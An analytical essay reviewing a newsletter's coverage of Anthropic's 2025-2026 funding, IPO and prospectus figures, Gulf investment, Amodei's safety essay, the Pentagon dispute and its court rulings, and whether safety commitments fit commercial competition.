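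The $14 billion now looks low. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*, cited CNBC in valuing Menlo's stake at $25 billion at the IPO price. That price was 41% above the Series H price, so the same stake would have been worth nearly $18 billion in July. The two outlets may have counted different vehicles, or Renbarger's source may have used an older share price. Either way, CNBC's figure supports the scoop's main point that one investment had transformed the firm.

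### The IPO as a test

In their issue of October 2, 2026, Dotan and colleagues treated Anthropic's IPO as a test of the AI boom. If the full accounts showed "still-booming revenue growth", they wrote, the boom would last much longer, and if growth was slowing, the industry faced a rough time. They doubted that public investors would welcome the IPO. Two other companies had just put off their IPOs, Anthropic had already postponed its own from October, and investors were asking whether its valuation could reach $2 trillion.

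They had only the draft prospectus that Reuters had obtained. Sources give different dates for the filing because Anthropic filed more than once. It submitted a confidential draft at the start of June, which Fortune (2026) covered. The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is dated October 26. An amendment on November 2 added third-quarter results.

Newcomer reported one important number more accurately than its source, Reuters. Reuters wrote that Anthropic planned to spend $518 billion on cloud services, computing and infrastructure in the "coming year", while Dotan and colleagues wrote "coming years". Anthropic could not have planned to spend that much in one year, because the November amendment put total commitments at $895 billion, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months and much of the rest after 2030.

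Reuters also reported a net loss of $42 billion for 2025, of which about $34 billion was an accounting charge on notes Anthropic had sold that convert into shares. If a company borrows $1 billion this way and its shares then triple in value, the notes are worth $3 billion and the company records a $2 billion loss, even though it has paid out no cash. The operating loss of about $8 billion, which Newcomer used, gives a better idea of what the business cost to run.

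Newcomer's caveat that the draft stopped short of the Opus 4.6 model proved important. Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Quarterly revenue then rose to $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $17 billion in the third.

These results leave the test inconclusive. Revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, a pace that would multiply it more than fourfold in a year, but it had grown by 144% in the quarter before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blamed the slowdown on a period when Anthropic's models had lost ground to OpenAI's, and expected growth to pick up again. Sacra's estimates show no sign of a pickup yet, with run-rate revenue rising 23%, from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October. Newcomer had set no threshold, so optimists and pessimists could both claim that the accounts proved them right.

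Profit was also mixed. In the third quarter Anthropic took in $1.72 for every dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure, up from 68 cents a year earlier but down from $2.08 in the second quarter. The company attributed the fall in its margin mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. Semafor's *What's behind Anthropic's $65B raise?* (2026) described a deal to rent capacity from xAI for $1.25 billion a month, which may account for much of that $5 billion.

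Dotan and colleagues were less convincing when they wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking "desperately needed capital." At the end of September Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly twice the commitments due over the next year, and its operations had brought in $6.6 billion of cash since January. It did need more money in the longer term, since about half of the $895 billion falls due before 2031.

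Investors were keener than the October issue had suggested. They placed orders for about $400 billion of stock, according to CNBC, and Anthropic set the price at $83 a share, above its planned range of $70 to $78. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever*, explains that the headline total combines two sales. The IPO raised $81.3 billion from 980 million shares, and seven companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of stock privately at the same price. The IPO alone beat the $75 billion record SpaceX had set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

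Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that the banks running the sale had used their option to buy 147 million more shares. This raised the IPO to $93.5 billion and the combined total to $119.5 billion. Nearly $2 billion of the proceeds did not go to the company, because existing shareholders sold about 24 million of the shares.

At its IPO price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion. Its valuation passed $2 trillion only briefly, when trading opened at $111.50 on November 19 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The shares closed that day at just over $97 and fell to $88.91 the next, which was still 7% above the IPO price but a fifth below the opening price. The Nasdaq fell 10% that week, so the drop is weak evidence about Anthropic in particular.

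## Does Newcomer think safety and commercial competition fit together?

Newcomer's writers have never given a definitive answer, but they grew more hopeful over three weekly posts. In September 2025, Jonathan Weber and Madeline Renbarger argued that competing at the top of AI costs so much that companies compromise their principles. In January 2026, they hoped that customers and investors were rewarding Anthropic for its caution. By March, joined by Eric Newcomer and Tom Dotan, they treated it as settled that a company can have both principles and a good product, and worried instead about politics.

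### Money from Qatar

Weber and Renbarger wrote in September that Amodei had run into the same problem as OpenAI, another company with a mission. Building leading models takes many billions of dollars, they said, and "you can't always stand on principle." They cited the Qatar Investment Authority, a state fund that was one of at least 19 named investors in Anthropic's $13 billion round.

Amodei had explained himself to staff in July, in a Slack message that WIRED obtained. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*, he accepted that investment from Qatar and the United Arab Emirates would "enrich dictators", but thought that never letting a bad person benefit from Anthropic's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on." He reasoned that Anthropic would struggle to stay at the frontier without the capital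 available in the Gulf, which he put at more than $100 billion, according to Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI*. "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are," he wrote, according to The American Bazaar.

Futurism saw the message as another case of an AI company dropping its ethics when it needed cash. Amodei's earlier writing strengthens the criticism, because he had argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI arrives.

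Amodei's argument that Anthropic needed the money looks weak for this particular round. Investors had offered far more than Anthropic first sought, and Weber and Renbarger thought it could have raised even more, so it could probably have done without Qatar. But Amodei was writing before the round closed, and he was thinking about larger rounds over the coming years. The newsletter called the decision a "climb-down", which is fair only for Anthropic's own fundraising, because in the FTX sale it had reportedly kept out Saudi buyers but not a fund with ties to Abu Dhabi.

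The political spectrum in the September post ranked companies by how they engage with "responsible AI". Weber and Renbarger put Sam Altman at center-right, between Google and Musk, "to be with the times". They put Amodei at center-left because he worried more about the social effects of unrestrained capitalism in technology. The spectrum mixes a company's view of AI risk with its party politics. Altman's position seems to depend on his dealings with the Trump administration, and Musk's on the opinions that his chatbot Grok gives. The scale has no place for a conservative who wants strict safety testing. It also can't account for the decision to take Qatar's money, which was neither left-wing nor right-wing.

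Weber and Renbarger admitted they didn't know whether business customers cared about Anthropic's ethics, but they thought its commitments had helped it keep employees. They gave no figures, but the idea is plausible, because leading AI researchers can choose among several rich employers and may well care what their work is for. So even in their most skeptical post, they allowed that safety could be a competitive advantage, at least in hiring.

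### Amodei's essay

In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of about 19,000 words on the dangers of AI, from systems that act against their makers to mass unemployment. He called for laws requiring leading labs to disclose how they test their models and keep them safe. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had accused him of seeking "regulatory capture", which means shaping regulation to benefit one's own company or industry.

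In *Anthropic's Throwdown on AI Safety Almost Got Lost*, Weber and Renbarger (2026) defended Amodei by arguing that he had held these views since before Anthropic existed. They allowed that Sacks and others who thought the dangers were exaggerated might be right, then asked, "But what if they're wrong?" They argued that it would be foolhardy to dismiss terrible outcomes because nobody understands AI well enough to rule them out.

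Amodei's consistency is good evidence that he is sincere, but weaker evidence against the charge of regulatory capture, since people can sincerely propose rules that favor them. Anthropic says it already makes these disclosures voluntarily, so a law would require little change from it and might require more from its rivals. But in the usual account of regulatory capture, a large company backs rules that small competitors can't afford to follow, and these rules would mostly apply to leading labs as rich as Anthropic.

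According to the essay, Anthropic's filter for blocking answers about biological weapons adds about 5% to the cost of running its models. A competitor that skips the filter can charge less or keep the difference, which counts against the idea that the market rewards safety by itself. Amodei noted that not every company would do this work unless the law required it.

Weber and Renbarger nonetheless ended by suggesting that customers and investors might be "rewarding him for his well-reasoned approach," and added, "Let's hope so." Good evidence for this would be customers who chose Claude over an equally good, cheaper model and gave safety as their reason. A jump in sales after a public stand on safety, with the product unchanged, would also support it. Revenue growth alone can't show it, because better products would produce the same growth.

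Product quality also explains the timing of Anthropic's growth better. In *Understanding Anthropic*, Hobart (2026) traces that growth to software engineers and to Claude Code, the company's programming tool, which took off at the end of 2025. He reports that business users at the 95th percentile of Claude Code use spend about 20 times as much a month as business users who don't use it. Quarterly revenue growth rose from 48% at the end of 2025 to 132% in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic had been stressing safety for years by then, so that emphasis can't easily account for a sudden acceleration.

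Investors don't seem to have paid extra for safety either. Anthropic was about to raise money at a valuation of $350 billion before the new cash, or about 39 times its run-rate revenue at the end of 2025. OpenAI was reportedly seeking $730 billion on the same basis, according to Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*. That is 37 to 49 times outside estimates of its run-rate revenue. Anthropic was growing about three times as fast, and investors usually pay more for faster growth. The comparison is rough, but any premium for safety was too small to see in it.

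Shakeel Hashim's Transformer piece was much harsher on the same essay. Amodei expected powerful AI within one or two years but wanted to start with transparency laws and add binding rules later. Hashim pointed out that California had taken nearly three years after ChatGPT's release to pass even a light transparency law. He also asked why someone who feared undemocratic countries with large data centers was letting such countries profit from his company. And he expected the IPO to weaken Anthropic's governance just as Amodei was saying that good governance of AI companies would matter more.

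Hashim's point about timing is hard to answer because it uses Amodei's own dates. Amodei argues that rules written too early may turn into "safety theater", and that evidence from transparency laws would lead to better rules. Weber and Renbarger praised him for starting the debate but didn't ask whether his remedies were strong enough for the dangers he described. The free parts of the two 2026 posts don't mention Qatar.

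### The leaked memo

Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* quotes a post in which he called its staff "Leftwing nut jobs." The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, moved to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk. OpenAI quickly made its own deal with the department.

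On February 27 Amodei told his staff why he thought the administration disliked Anthropic. He wrote that the company had not donated to Trump or praised him, and that it had supported regulation, told the truth about job losses and kept to its limits on military use. The Information published the message on March 4. The next day Amodei apologized and the department formally notified the company of its designation. Nolan (2026) also reported both events in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'*.

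On March 6, Newcomer, Weber and colleagues (2026) responded in *Anthropic's Poorly Timed Truth-Telling*, calling Amodei's account "obviously true" but its timing terrible. They argued that the two sides had seemed close to a resolution and that the leak appeared to have wrecked the talks. They added that the government had many ways to make things very difficult for Anthropic, and that even the company's supporters didn't want it to make clumsy moves.

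The four writers also saw gains for Anthropic. More than a million people a day were signing up for Claude, and OpenAI's vice president of research had just left for Anthropic. They compared OpenAI's trouble to the #DeleteUber campaign, when customers abandoned Uber in protest. They also argued that Trump was deeply unpopular, and that Anthropic could be one of the few companies in good standing if Democrats won the midterms and later the White House.

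"Obviously true" was too strong, because judges have since disagreed about the government's motives. In August a federal judge found that the administration had punished Anthropic for protected speech, as CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reported. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) covers the same ruling. But on September 25 the D.C. Circuit, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), voted two to one to uphold the department's exclusion of Claude. The majority held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supported regulation. The two courts were reviewing different measures, so both rulings can stand. Amodei had listed the limits on military use among his reasons, which fits the appeals court's view, but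 the part of his account about donations and praise remains unproven.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on November 20, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the exclusion stands. In March, Newcomer's writers had cited a legal blog's prediction that the designation would not survive its first contact with the courts. That prediction looks overconfident so far.

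The surge in sign-ups is better evidence than revenue growth that a public stand can win customers, because it closely followed the dispute. But the newsletter attributed it to "Trump-hating liberals", who may have signed up more to oppose the president than to support AI safety. Many of them may never have paid, and Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses.

It is too early to judge the longer-term prediction. On November 10, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* ran the headline "US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation", which is the kind of change hoped for in the March post. But politicians who want to regulate AI won't necessarily treat an AI company well. The attacks have also continued. In August Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic's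 Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that plenty of industries do well under safety regulation.

### Do investors endanger safety or pay for it?

Critics outside the newsletter have worried since Amazon's first investment in 2023 that commercial backers would gradually push safety aside. A profit-seeking investor wants faster releases and higher sales, and stronger safeguards can hinder both. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch whether safeguards slow Anthropic's products or limit what it earns from its best models.

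Anthropic's shareholders have little formal power to act on such wishes. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its owners' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. According to its registration statement, a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, can elect a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven founders gets 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, so outside shareholders can't outvote the founders even if they all agree. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), written before the filing, left open whether the founders would have control and whether the trust would keep its role.

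Anthropic also faces pressure from its rivals, which founder control can't protect it from. In February 2026 it replaced its self-imposed limits on developing new models with a nonbinding framework that it can change. It said that shortcomings in the old policy could hinder its ability to compete, according to a news report that the blogger Currier quotes. This is the best evidence for the critics, but it suggests a somewhat different worry, because Anthropic loosened its policy in response to rivals rather than votes.

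The argument for taking the money is that Amazon wanted a leading model and would presumably have paid someone else for it if Anthropic had refused. The billions might then have gone to a lab that cared less about safety. On this view, Anthropic uses the demand for AI to raise money and spends some of it on research that nobody else would fund. Even 5% of the $65 billion it raised in May 2026 would be more than $3 billion, far more than it could expect from donors.

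The other 95% would mostly make AI more capable, so the argument works only if someone else would have built similar models anyway. That is doubtful for the early years. Hobart notes that four of the seven founders had written OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which describe how models improve predictably with more computing power and data. Without them, Amazon might have found no other startup worth billions, and the race might have had one fewer strong competitor. By 2026, with several companies close to the frontier, it is easier to believe that similar models would exist without Anthropic.

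Anthropic claims a further benefit, which it calls a "race to the top". As Dubach describes the theory in *Two Anthropics*, safety-minded labs have to be at the frontier, and once there they can get their rivals to raise their standards by competing on safety. This explains why Amodei could see Gulf money as serving the mission. Other labs did adopt similar safety policies, but Dubach points out that they all faced the same pressure from regulators, which could have produced the same result. Anthropic also loosened its own policy when the competition grew, which the theory has to account for.

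### Safety as a business strategy

Some people suspect that talk of safety is mainly marketing, since warnings about dangerous models advertise the models' power and a careful image reassures corporate buyers. Hashim, who wants Amodei to go further, feared that Amodei's modest proposals would make it easy to dismiss him as "just another tech CEO crying wolf".

What Anthropic gives up is better evidence of its sincerity than its essays, since a cynical company could publish the same ones. In the Pentagon dispute, it risked a $200 million contract. That was only about 1.4% of its run-rate revenue in February 2026, but Anthropic also lost its other federal business and put at risk its sales to companies that work for the military. A company with purely commercial motives would probably have compromised. The February change in its safety policy is evidence against its sincerity, since Anthropic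 gave up binding limits when they threatened to slow it down.

Anthropic also told investors that its views could cost them money. It warned in the prospectus that its stance on AI policy might bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", a passage quoted by Axios and reprinted by Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*. The company said possible results included selective enforcement, worse treatment in government contracts and visa trouble for its staff, but that it expected to keep speaking out. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, adds that Anthropic expected the Pentagon fight to deter some customers however the courts ruled.

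Companies have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of, and Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) notes that warnings about government policy are routine. Anthropic's warning deserves more weight than most because much of what it describes had already happened. It supports the March post's claim that candor was hurting Anthropic politically. Investors could read the warning three weeks before the listing and still paid more than the planned price range. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* had suggested that the military ban might repel some investors and attract others, but we can't tell from the share price how many of each there were.
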